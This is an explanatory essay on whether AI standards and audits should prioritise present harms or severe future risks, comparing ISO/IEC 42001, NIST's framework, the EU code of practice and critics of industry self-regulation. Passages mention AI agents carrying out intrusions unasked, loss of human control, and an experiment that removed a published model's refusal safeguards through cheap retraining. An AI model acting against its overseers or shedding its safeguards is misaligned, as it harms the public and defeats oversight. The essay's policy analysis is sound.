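# Should AI standards target present harms or future risks, and can one regime cover both?

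## What AI standards and audits are, and what counts as a present harm or a future risk

An AI standard is a written specification of what an AI system, or the organisation behind it, should do or achieve. An AI audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of such a system or organisation to check a claim or whether a standard has been met. Governments, companies and their customers use both to decide which AI is acceptable. Some of the people who write standards and perform audits want them to address harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination in hiring or fake sexual images of real people. Others want them to address severe future risks, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands of people, or the loss of human control over AI.

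### Standards, audits and the people who write them

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants may decide to follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. An outside firm can then audit the company by reading its records, interviewing its staff and checking whether it does what the standard requires. If it does, the firm issues a certificate, which gives an employer who has never seen the software some justified confidence in it, known as assurance.

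The employer can rely on an audit only if the auditor is competent, so there are also audit standards, which govern how auditors do their work. For example, ISO/IEC 42006 sets out the expertise that auditors need before their firm may certify anyone against ISO/IEC 42001, according to the British standards body BSI's page *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems*. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes standards for AI from standards for audits, and distinguishes both from regulatory oversight, which is the enforcement of law. Auditors may supply evidence to a regulator, but only the regulator can impose legal consequences.

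Several kinds of organisation write standards. ISO and IEC are worldwide organisations whose members are national standards bodies, and their joint subcommittee handles AI. CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes voluntary guidance for companies. Companies also write rules for themselves. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that leading technology executives signed a voluntary framework for self-regulation at a meeting with President Trump in September 2026.

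Outsiders cannot always read the result. The White House finished a separate voluntary framework for evaluating AI models by its deadline of 1 August 2026. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would use the framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. A secret framework may still help the government, but it gives the public very little assurance.

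(A note on names. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". As Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. "SI" in recent NIST titles is simply the new label for AI.)

A voluntary standard can still gain force, most directly through law. In the EU, a company that follows certain standards gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume it complies with the matching legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise. NSAI's *Information technology* (2026), the Irish standards body's sales page for 42001, carries a warning that only standards the EU has cited in its Official Journal give this presumption, so adoption as a European standard is not enough.

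Supervisors can have a similar effect without new legislation. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, gives bank examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI, with sections on testing, documentation and internal audit (OCC, 2026). Banks that know what examiners will look for have a strong reason to have it ready.

Contracts and insurance put financial pressure on companies to follow standards that are formally voluntary. A customer can make certification a condition of purchase, so that a supplier who lets the certificate lapse is in breach of contract. An insurer can charge more, or refuse cover, if a company cannot show that it follows a recognised standard. A company that needs the customer or the policy therefore has little choice but to comply.

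### What ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework require

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) covers organisations of any size that provide or use AI. It requires them to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat their AI risks, and assess the impact of their AI systems. They must also keep documents, run internal audits, have management review the results, and correct what went wrong. Annexes supply a reference list of controls and, for information only, some possible objectives and sources of risk.

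The December 2023 text is still current. CEN approved it without modification as a European standard on 13 March 2026, and standards bodies in 34 countries had until September to give it national status. *Artificial intelligence management system* (BSI, 2026) confirms that the two editions do not differ technically.

ISO describes the approach as risk-based and process-oriented. The introduction lists safety, security, fairness and transparency as concerns that an organisation should have processes for, without ranking them. The hiring-software company can therefore put discrimination first in its risk register, a laboratory that trains very capable models can put the risk of those models helping with biological weapons first in its own, and both can earn the same certificate.

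The American counterpart, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, works in much the same way. NIST released it on 26 January 2023 for voluntary use. It has four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (understand the context and identify risks), measure (assess and track them) and manage (decide what to do about them). The agency's project page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists two later additions, a profile for generative AI from July 2024 and a concept note on critical infrastructure from April 2026. Version 1.0 remains current while NIST revises it.

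NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the framework, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Under that definition, a common harm of moderate size and a rare catastrophe could count as equal risks. But comparing them requires a probability for each, and there is no agreed probability for the most disputed risks. NIST sensibly cautions that being unable to measure a risk does not show that it is either high or low.

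NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Each organisation sets its own, within the law and the norms of its sector, and gives the most urgent attention to the risks it judges highest. NIST does add that systems that deal directly with people, or that developers trained on sensitive personal data, may call for higher initial priority, which leans towards present harms. It also says that an organisation should halt development and deployment until it can manage the risk if either severe harms are actually occurring or catastrophic risks are present. The framework gives no guidance on whether a company that can pay for only one team of testers should have it test for present harms or future risks.

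Even a framework that doesn't rank present harms against future risks can favor one through its choice of examples. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes AI risks as long- or short-term and high- or low-probability, and lists managing harmful bias as a characteristic of trustworthy AI. According to a notice above the text, the White House told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Most of those references concern harms that people already complain of, and it is not yet clear how much of the framework's coverage of such harms will remain in the revised version.

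### Two traditions of auditing

AI auditing has two origins, which explain much of the current dispute. The older tradition took shape in the late 2010s, when researchers began to check whether systems already in use treated groups of people unequally. In *Gender Shades* (2018), a well-known early example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran commercial face-analysis software on photographs sorted by sex and skin tone and found that it was wrong most often about darker-skinned women. Audits of this kind compare outcomes between groups. An auditor of a hiring tool, for example, would check whether it passes equally qualified men and women at the same rate. "Model cards", short documents in which developers report a model's intended uses and measured performance, also date from this period, and Manheim and colleagues note that they have become common.

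The younger tradition dates from about 2023 and concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. It applies mainly to frontier developers, the companies whose models are at or near the highest current capability. Testers try to find out, preferably before release, what a model could do in the wrong hands or on its own. Manheim and colleagues give the example of the red-teaming of OpenAI's GPT-4, in which people deliberately tried to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a company policy, then named the abilities to watch for: cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, persuasion, and model autonomy. Such policies often contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards.

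The younger tradition of testing for dangerous abilities is still developing its methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) came out as a first draft for public comment on 24 November 2026. "Uplift" is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. Guidance on measuring it is the start of an audit standard for dangerous-ability tests, comparable to 42006 for management systems.

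A bias audit measures how differently a system that is making decisions now treats different groups. A dangerous-ability test estimates what harm somebody might do with a system later, which everyone hopes will never happen. Auditors trained in one tradition can easily find the other's evidence irrelevant.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

People usually describe this divide as one between near-term and long-term concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the pair mixes up four separate dimensions, each of them a spectrum:

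- Capabilities: does the issue arise from today's AI systems, or from much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: do the effects on society come at once, or much further in the future?
- Certainty: how well do people understand the issue, and how speculative is it?
- Extremity: how large in scale could the effects be?

Writers often switch between different meanings of "near-term" and "long-term" without noticing. One definition that Prunkl and Whittlestone examine calls an issue near-term if society is grappling with it today, which concerns timing, and long-term if it depends on much more advanced AI, which concerns capability. This confusion affects debates about risk. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon, but Bostrom's argument had never depended on their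 coming soon. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the two actually disagreed about how important and how tractable it is to work on the risk today, which the survey did not cover.

The dimensions are related. Someone who cares most about extreme outcomes will often have to accept speculation, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension between extremity and certainty drives much of the divide. But a concern can be near-term on one dimension and long-term on another, and the binary obscures such cases. For example, Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality, a question that is near-term in capability and long-term in impact.

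For standards, present harms and future risks differ mainly in certainty and severity. A present harm is a documented harm that AI is already causing. A future risk is a possible harm that has not yet occurred, or has not occurred at the scale people fear. It is severe if it could kill many people or be irreversible. A risk is "speculative" if nobody can yet estimate its likelihood from observed cases. People in this debate disagree about which risks are speculative.

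Four cases show how the dimensions separate.

| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Current AI, often quite simple | Immediate for the applicant; may entrench inequality over decades | High: auditors can compare outcomes between groups | Serious for each person, wide in total, not lethal |
| AI-made sexual abuse images | Current image generators | Immediate, and lasting while copies circulate | High: victims and images exist | Grave for each victim; numbers grow as tools get cheaper |
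| AI-run cyberattacks | Current AI agents, with more danger from stronger ones | Immediate once an attack begins | Mixed: intrusions have happened, a mass-casualty attack has not | From theft to the failure of hospitals or power grids |
| Loss of human control | Mostly AI more capable than today's | Possibly permanent | Low and disputed; smaller failures of control do occur | Extreme, up to human extinction |

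The hiring tool and the abuse images are present harms, and loss of control on the scale people fear is a future risk. Cyberattacks belong in both groups because ordinary ones already happen and catastrophic ones do not yet, though the same model, and quite possibly the same test, may be relevant to each. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 participants, shows practitioners already dealing with this mixture. The incidents discussed included attacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. An intrusion is misuse if a criminal orders it, but if an AI agent commits it unasked, it is an unintended action and also a small failure of control.

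Cases can also move between the two categories. Manheim and colleagues recall that until early 2023, people assumed models that only produced text could not carry out multi-step projects. Then programs such as AutoGPT did so by chaining several instances of a model together. No internal audit had tested for this because it was speculative at the time. A standard that classifies risks only when it is drafted will have some of them in the wrong category within a year or two.

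In EU law, a "high-risk system" is one used in a listed sensitive area such as hiring, credit or policing, or as a safety part of a regulated product, so despite the word "risk," the label mostly covers present harms. "Systemic risk" means large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

### More than two camps

Like the issues, the people who debate them do not divide neatly in two. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) starts with an open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers working on the dangers of AI objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and neglected harms that the industry was already causing. Commentators saw the exchange as a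 battle between "AI ethics" and "AI safety".

Bristow and colleagues regard those two camps as stereotypes with some truth in them. People near the "safety" pole tend to think uncontrollable AI agents are much more likely than people near the "ethics" pole do. They also lean towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while people near the "ethics" pole lean towards protecting those who already carry the heaviest burdens. But people also disagree about whether openly released models are dangerous, whether AI companies hold too much power, and whether talk of extinction serves those companies' interests, and many hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. Security professionals, open-source developers and people outside the rich countries have their own priorities. The supposed opponents also agree on a good deal. For example, they support robust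 regulation and believe that technology companies usually do not take responsibility seriously.

*Views on AI aren't binary* shows that some prominent people hold mixed positions, but it is an essay without survey data, so it doesn't measure how common those positions are. It is also useful on vocabulary. Bristow and colleagues point out that reserving the word "safety" for extinction implies that biased policing is not a safety issue for the people it affects. Calling discrimination "near-term" and control failures "long-term" is also misleading, because discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future and control failures could do serious harm within a decade.

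Most views on what AI standards and audits should target fall into four positions, and a person may hold any of them for reasons that come from either supposed camp. Those who put present harms first want standards to deal with harms that auditors can already measure before anyone gives scarce attention to conjecture. Those who put severe future risks first want standards to concentrate on catastrophes, because there may be no chance to correct the rules after one. Supporters of a single regime want both audited under one set of institutions and rules, even if the tests differ, and some propose a standing board to keep the audit standards up to date. Supporters of separate regimes want different institutions for each, because the evidence, the expertise and often the companies are different.

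## The case for standards aimed at present harms

People who want standards to address present harms before future risks give four main reasons. The harms are documented, and investigators can identify the people affected. A standard needs something an auditor can measure, and present harms can be measured. Companies have a limited number of testers, so testing for unlikely dangers leaves less time to test for likely ones. And when debate focuses on distant dangers, companies get to decide what "safety" means. Each reason can be accepted without the others, and some are much stronger than others.

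### An argument about the order of a list

CDT Europe, the Brussels branch of the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, made the most complete case for addressing present harms in December 2024, when it commented on a draft EU code of practice. The code was meant to tell developers of the most capable general-purpose models how to meet their legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The draft's list of those risks began with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and also included loss of control. Discrimination came last, and was included only if it was "large-scale" and "illegal". The list omitted sexual abuse imagery and invasions of privacy.

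CDT Europe accepted the AI Act's definition of risk, which, like NIST's, combines likelihood and severity. It objected that the drafters had put some risks at the top because of their potential severity, with little evidence that they were likely, and called this prioritization "backwards". Surveys of the research from 2024 had found no clear sign that then-current models added much to the danger of cyberattacks or biological weapons that existing technology already posed, though AI-run intrusions have happened since. Loss of control was still "fuzzily conceptualised", while evidence of bias in existing models was plentiful.

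The order mattered because developers must prioritize the risks listed in the code and may well read the first as the most important. So CDT Europe asked the drafters to widen the entry on discrimination and to add child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, privacy violations and mass surveillance. It also asked them to reorder the list from least to most speculative, or to state that the order was random. The final code, published in July 2025, did not follow this advice.

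CDT Europe starts from both likelihood and severity, but a list that runs from least to most speculative ranks risks by evidence alone and ignores severity. Suppose one harm is certain to hurt 1,000 people a year, and another has an unknown chance of hurting a million. The uncertain harm is larger in expectation only if its chance is above 1 in 1,000 a year. If informed estimates of that chance run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, multiplying likelihood by severity doesn't show which harm is larger. Starting with the well-evidenced harm is then defensible, but someone who especially wants to avoid irreversible outcomes could just as consistently start with the uncertain one.

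### How well documented the harms are

The evidence of present harm is strongest for sexual abuse imagery. CDT Europe cited reports from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, and research that found child abuse images in the training data of image generators. It also explained that the detection methods known to work identify only images that investigators have already catalogued, so they miss newly generated ones. That is a good reason to put requirements on the model itself, such as checks on its training data, instead of relying on platforms to catch the output later.

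The evidence of discrimination by general-purpose models is real but less direct. The studies that CDT Europe cited found that language models judged people's employability and criminality by their dialect, repeated race-based medical claims, and showed racial and gender bias in hiring tasks. These studies tested models and did not track real applicants who lost jobs. Concluding that people will be wronged requires assuming that employers will use the models to screen them and that nobody will correct the bias. CDT Europe itself relied on "the likelihood" that companies would build such models into many kinds of decision, which is a modest forecast. The studies also date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced most of the models involved.

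Documented and speculative harms differ partly in how many untested steps lie between the evidence and the harm. Discrimination involves fewer of these steps than a loss of human control does, and an auditor can check each one.

This argument depends on who is harmed as well as on the evidence. CDT Europe wanted the words "large-scale" removed because they could lower the priority of discrimination against small minorities, even though the whole purpose of the right to non-discrimination is to protect minorities. Müller and Spielkamp develop the point in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. They take long-term risks seriously and agree that future people matter, but they reject a debate focused solely on artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical systems with general cognitive abilities.

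Müller and Spielkamp's main target is longtermism, which they define as the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions. In a longtermist calculation, they argue, even a 1% chance of affecting a virtually endless line of future generations outweighs anything that affects only people alive now, including a violation of somebody's rights. Yet on many moral views, a benefit elsewhere cannot compensate for violating a basic right. If Müller and Spielkamp are right, better forecasts would not end the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether to multiply probabilities by numbers of people at all.

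This works well against arguments that depend on astronomical numbers, but much less well against arguments about ordinary catastrophes. An engineered pandemic could kill people who are alive today and have rights too, so the case for preventing it doesn't depend on counting future generations. It doesn't matter that we can't yet say who the victims would be, just as no one objects to fire codes because a building's future occupants are unknown.

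### What an auditor can measure

To pass or fail a company, an auditor needs a claim that evidence could contradict. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, applied this requirement to extinction warnings in September 2026, telling CNN that "scientific claims require falsifiability." A bias audit of a hiring tool easily meets the requirement. It is much harder to say what result, short of the catastrophe itself, would show that a company had failed to prevent the end of civilisation.

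Müller and Spielkamp also object to the probabilities people attach to such warnings. Some probabilities are frequencies, which anyone can check by repeating a trial, such as a coin toss. The probability that AGI will arrive by a certain year, or that it will kill everyone, comes from asking experts about something that has never happened. They consider it false precision to treat these estimates like frequencies.

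Older industries did better at defining acceptable risk. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk that people already accept in daily life. Engineers can test a design against a number like that. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI, so the question "How safe is safe enough?" has no public answer.

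One objection is that measurable risks may not be the most important ones. Under a standard built around what is easy to measure, a company could pass every test without auditors examining its worst risk. NIST cautions that an inability to measure a risk does not show that the risk is low.

Many present harms are hard to measure, which should concern supporters of standards aimed at them. Müller and Spielkamp write that longtermist arithmetic draws attention away from "harder-to-quantify but immediate impacts", such as those on dignity and justice, and the slow erosion of democratic institutions. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) includes data centres and AI-equipped warfare among the neglected subjects, and these would require quite different measurements from a bias audit. Even bias is hard to measure in a general-purpose model. CDT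 Europe acknowledged that tests of such models are disconnected from the settings in which people use them, and asked that developers share much more information so that companies building products could interpret the results.

Testers can measure parts of some future risks well. No one can observe how often AI helps a terrorist kill thousands of people, but testers can measure how much a model improves novices' performance on a laboratory task, and a claim about that improvement is as falsifiable as any claim about hiring. Measurability therefore depends on how precise a claim is, and claims about both present harms and future risks can be precise or vague.

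The nuclear example supports the same conclusion. Starr's limit successfully addressed a severe future risk without a long record of reactor disasters to respond to. Engineers worked out how an accident could happen, estimated the chance of each step and designed against it. They could do this because cause and effect is far better understood in reactors than in AI systems that might escape human control. Khlaaf's demand is best read as a request for that kind of analysis. It rules out a requirement to "prevent loss of control", which no auditor could apply, but allows tests for specific steps towards loss of control.

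### Limited capacity

CDT Europe argued that if the evidence for a danger is thin, devoting substantial resources to it "would be a poor allocation of providers' limited capacities". The group was thinking particularly of small companies and open-source projects, which its submission raises again at the end, and the argument is persuasive for them. If a project has two people who can test a model before release, and they spend a month testing whether it helps with radiological weapons, the project will probably release the model without seriously checking whether it can produce abuse imagery.

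The argument is weaker for the companies that systemic-risk rules mostly concern. Testing capacity at OpenAI or Google depends partly on how much the company chooses to spend, and a standard can require it to hire more testers. Specialists, the weeks before a release, and senior managers' attention remain scarce even at these companies. But a company would not gain expertise in discrimination law by dismissing a biosecurity specialist.

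Ranking two tasks is also different from dividing time between them. Testers tend to find the most problems in the first weeks of any kind of test. A team that has spent most of a year looking for bias may well find less in another week of that work than in a first week spent on something nobody has examined. Limited capacity is therefore usually a reason to divide the effort, with larger shares for more likely or worse harms. It justifies working strictly down a list only when there is hardly any capacity to divide.

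Müller and Spielkamp offer some evidence that AI companies divide their effort badly between present harms and future risks. They looked at job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2025 and found substantial hiring for what they call more speculative scenarios, but fewer research openings on the effects of AI on society. They also cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety research. The advertisements are a small, informal sample, and neither they nor the grants show that the money or people would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.

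Müller and Spielkamp also concede in a footnote to this passage that both companies "appropriately prioritize" tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Less than a year earlier, CDT Europe had given those same dangers as its leading example of misplaced priority. Two organisations with very similar values thus disagree about which tests waste a company's time. Anyone who wants to base a standard on the argument from limited capacity would first have to settle that disagreement.

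### Who decides what "safety" means

The word "safety" has not always suggested catastrophe. Wang (2024) recalls in *Contesting AI Safety* that in the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, it covered independent audits and harms such as discrimination. A year later, US Vice-President Kamala Harris spoke of a "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. Chen (2023) observes in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that many people applauded the mention of current harms, but that the speech still based policy on the idea of "safe AI".

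Critics think that the companies gained from this change. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI executives with the tobacco executives who decided in December 1953 to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead talk about enormous future dangers, which makes documented problems such as deepfakes look small and makes the companies look like the only people able to handle the technology. Official American and European lists of AI risks from 2016 and 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated the industry's extinction warning, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States.

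Sarah Myers West of AI Now says in the institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI* that OpenAI's calls for regulation always come with a qualifier that limits their scope. They concern AGI, or models above some threshold, "thus excluding everything that they already have out in commercial use". Timnit Gebru, co-author of the *Gender Shades* audit, takes a similar view in an interview summarised in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). Gebru says that executives present "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws. Gebru calls the result regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

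In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Boyan Milanov, also of the AI Now Institute, called proposals of this kind attempts by the companies to set their own standards. Khlaaf argued in *Nature* that AI should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as aviation and banking do.

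Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the accusation about motives with a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 10% or higher. Alexander adds that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere and that the industry did not invent it. Kayser-Bril's chronology is weaker evidence for a strategy, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the earlier official documents and the later speeches, and officials could have changed their minds after seeing them. Kayser-Bril doesn't insist on a secret plan, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked.

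Müller and Spielkamp say that long-term risks are convenient for companies because they do not threaten current business models, but that depends on the standard. A rule that could block the release of a new model threatens a developer's income far more than a bias audit does.

But sincere people can still write rules that suit themselves, so Alexander's evidence does not refute this part of the critics' case. Khlaaf and Myers West adopt Starr's division of labour, in which technologists estimate the size of a risk, and elected representatives and regulators decide how much of it the public should bear. A developer that writes its own capability thresholds does both jobs. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, raised the same issue in the title of a 2023 editorial in *Science*, "AI safety on whose terms?" As Lazar explains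 in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, they argued against a narrowly technical approach and for "sociotechnical" work that studies an AI system together with the institutions and people around it.

Lazar then helped organise a November 2023 workshop that brought safety researchers together with researchers on fairness and accountability. The workshop report, Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), treats present and future harms as one subject. In its account of the discussions, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society notes that community advocacy groups are missing from much work on AI safety, but acknowledges that it is unclear exactly what their role should be.

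A wider definition of safety would bring present harms into a standard but wouldn't give them priority. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a definition that covers every effort to prevent harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, and recommends judging each effort on its merits. An audit for discrimination would then be judged on the same terms as a test for biological weapons, and might rank lower.

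Taking the decision away from companies is also a good idea whichever harms one cares about most, since a developer that sets its own pass mark can set it too low for fairness as easily as for biosecurity. But an independent body might choose to focus on catastrophes, and a government might remove present harms from the list without any company asking. When the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, references to "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare" disappeared from its website, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, which cites Politico. Khlaaf, in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, responded by asking for evaluation insulated from industry partnerships. This would guard against pressure from companies, but the institute belongs to the British government, which could still change its priorities.

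## The case for standards aimed at severe future risks

People who want standards to put severe future risks first rarely deny that AI already does harm. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), one of the fullest defences of that priority, the legal scholar Noam Kolt begins with biased lending algorithms and hateful chatbots and says policymakers have a duty to tackle them. But the paper is mainly about "black swans", Nassim Taleb's name for events that have extreme effects, are hard to predict and look easy to explain afterwards.

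The argument for putting such events first has four steps. Some harms would be so large or permanent that learning from the first case is unacceptable. Standards take years to write, so the work has to start before the danger arrives. Markets and courts deal poorly with catastrophic losses, whereas laws against discrimination and defective products already exist. Finally, only developers can act on some risks, and only before they release a model. These steps depend on each other. For instance, if a competent standard took a month to write, it would often be reasonable to wait for clearer signs of danger.

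### Learning from disasters

In several dangerous industries, governments set limits on risk late, often only after an accident had hurt members of the public. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, give the example of American dams. The United States had no safety guidelines for federally owned dams until 1978, when Congress passed the Reclamation Safety of Dams Act. Several major dams had failed earlier that decade, including the Teton Dam in Idaho in 1976.

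The Teton Dam collapse killed 11 people, but the country survived it and engineers could learn from it. Supporters of standards for severe risks doubt that society will always be able to recover and learn from AI failures in the same way. Kolt imagines attackers who exploit a flaw in the AI systems that run aviation infrastructure, kill at least as many people as the attacks of 11 September 2001, and thereby set off a war, a harm that no compensation could make up for. Kolt adds that preventing harm is often much cheaper than repairing it, and that prevention leaves society free to choose different rules later.

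The dam industry learned from its accidents, which one could also take as a reason for patience with AI. But AI developers and regulators can learn the same way only if small disasters come before large ones. For cyberattacks they probably will, because AI-run intrusions already happen and investigators learn something from each one. An engineered pandemic could happen without any smaller outbreaks to learn from first. Even when there are warnings, somebody has to act on them, and Congress acted on dam safety only after several dams had failed.

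### The time it takes to write a standard

In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) drafted advice on catastrophic risks for NIST's AI framework. They assumed the advice would have to last about ten years. For comparison, they noted that ISO typically reviews its standards every five years and that NIST took four years to first update its cybersecurity framework.

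AI changes much faster than that. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes political institutions as very slow. He writes that within four years, AI models went from hardly being able to produce one sensible line of code to writing most of the software at the leading AI companies. A body that reviews its standards every five years could miss a change of that size.

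Starting early also has a problem, which Kolt discusses as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot predict its effects on society. By the time they can see the harm, the technology is part of everyday life, and changing it is slow and expensive. Supporters of early standards emphasise the danger of acting late, but the dilemma also implies that early standards will sometimes target the wrong thing.

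The advice from Barrett and colleagues has had mixed results. They suggested treating an AI system's ability to fill in web forms or send data to websites as a sign of high risk. AI agents now routinely do both, so the ability still matters but no longer distinguishes a few dangerous systems from the many ordinary ones. They also flagged systems that might improve themselves by writing code, a fairly unusual concern in 2022 that is now central to proposals from Amodei and others.

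Kolt proposes that regulators keep measuring what AI can do and test their own rules experimentally. A regulator could, for example, offer randomly assigned groups of people different rewards for finding flaws in AI systems and see which reward brings in the most useful reports. It could then plant flaws to check whether anyone notices. This would catch some mistakes early, but the regulator would need technical staff and permission to change its rules often.

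### Losses that markets and courts miss

Kolt gives two reasons why companies will not deal with catastrophic risks on their own. The leading companies are racing each other, so one that spends more time on safety may lose customers and prestige to one that spends less. Companies also do not pay for most of the harm they might cause.

Kolt illustrates the second reason with AI tools that write software. Suppose a tool writes code with a security hole, an engineer misses it, and criminals exploit the hole to rob the software's users. Those users never chose the tool, and they would struggle to prove that the tool's developer was responsible, since the engineer might be liable instead. If each user lost only a little, none would have much reason to sue, even if their combined losses were huge. If the software were widely used, the damage could exceed what the tool's developer or its insurer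 could pay.

Even if courts work perfectly, the threat of lawsuits gives a company a weaker incentive to prevent a disaster when the damage would exceed what it can pay. For example, a hypothetical company with assets of $20 billion could cause a disaster costing $100 billion. Bankruptcy would limit what it pays to $20 billion, so the threat of lawsuits gives it a reason to consider only a fifth of the loss.

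Present harms look easier for the law to handle than severe future risks. A rejected job applicant can bring a discrimination claim, and someone injured by a defective product can sue the manufacturer. Kolt notes that American agencies for consumer protection, employment and consumer finance were expected to write AI rules for their own fields. Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that existing legal doctrine is "ill-equipped" for the risks of highly capable AI. They want regulators to oversee the technology itself, starting in research and development, as well as its particular uses.

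This part of the case is weaker than its supporters suggest. A right to sue is of little use to applicants who never learn that software rejected them, which is one reason people want bias audits. Kolt's own example, insecure code, can cause harm today. The market-failure argument applies to any harm that is indirect, spread thinly over many people, or too large for anyone to pay for, and only the last of these is especially characteristic of catastrophes. Arbel and colleagues don't use their argument to exclude present harms, and their account of AI's risks starts with discrimination, fraud and privacy.

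### What only developers can do

Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a language model that Meta trained at an estimated cost of $5 million. When participants asked for help obtaining the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it, the model refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training that removed the safeguards, and the altered model gave advice. They could do this because Meta had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Once other people have copies of the weights, no audit can restore the safeguards, so any useful test has to come before publication.

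Some dangers could also arise before a company releases a model, because companies use their newest models internally, including for AI research. Nobody outside the company can act on those dangers unless the company gives them access.

Barrett and colleagues give the developer of a general-purpose model only the jobs for which it has far more information than its customers: dealing with risks during development, forbidding the most dangerous uses, and telling customers what they need to know. A customer who builds a medical product on the model would assess that product's risks.

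The claim that only developers can act, and only before release, is correct for published weights and for internal use. It is less convincing for a model that stays on the developer's own servers, because the developer can add a filter or withdraw the model later. People other than developers can also make an attack harder. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe is not the hardest part of making and using a biological weapon. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) combines duties for developers with public investment in defences against biological attacks and cyberattacks.

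Some present harms, such as the abuse images in training data that concern CDT Europe, also require action before release. Developers therefore need to act early on both kinds of risk, though mistakes about a catastrophic risk would do more damage.

### What these standards would contain

NIST's framework already asks organisations to consider risks to society. Barrett and colleagues found, however, that it treated catastrophes mostly as a challenge for the framework and gave little detailed advice about them. They proposed several additions:

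- A company should record scenarios with severe consequences and keep track of them, even if it cannot yet measure their probability or size.
- It should rate possible harms on a five-level scale, with named warning signs for the top levels. These include failures that could hit several essential services at once, and goals that a developer has specified badly.
- It should decide in advance which risks are unacceptable. For example, it might refuse to build an agent that could physically hurt people if there were a substantial chance that its goals were wrong in a way nobody could detect.
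- It should increase the computing power used to train its most advanced models by no more than about three times at each step, and test the model after every step, because new abilities can appear without warning.

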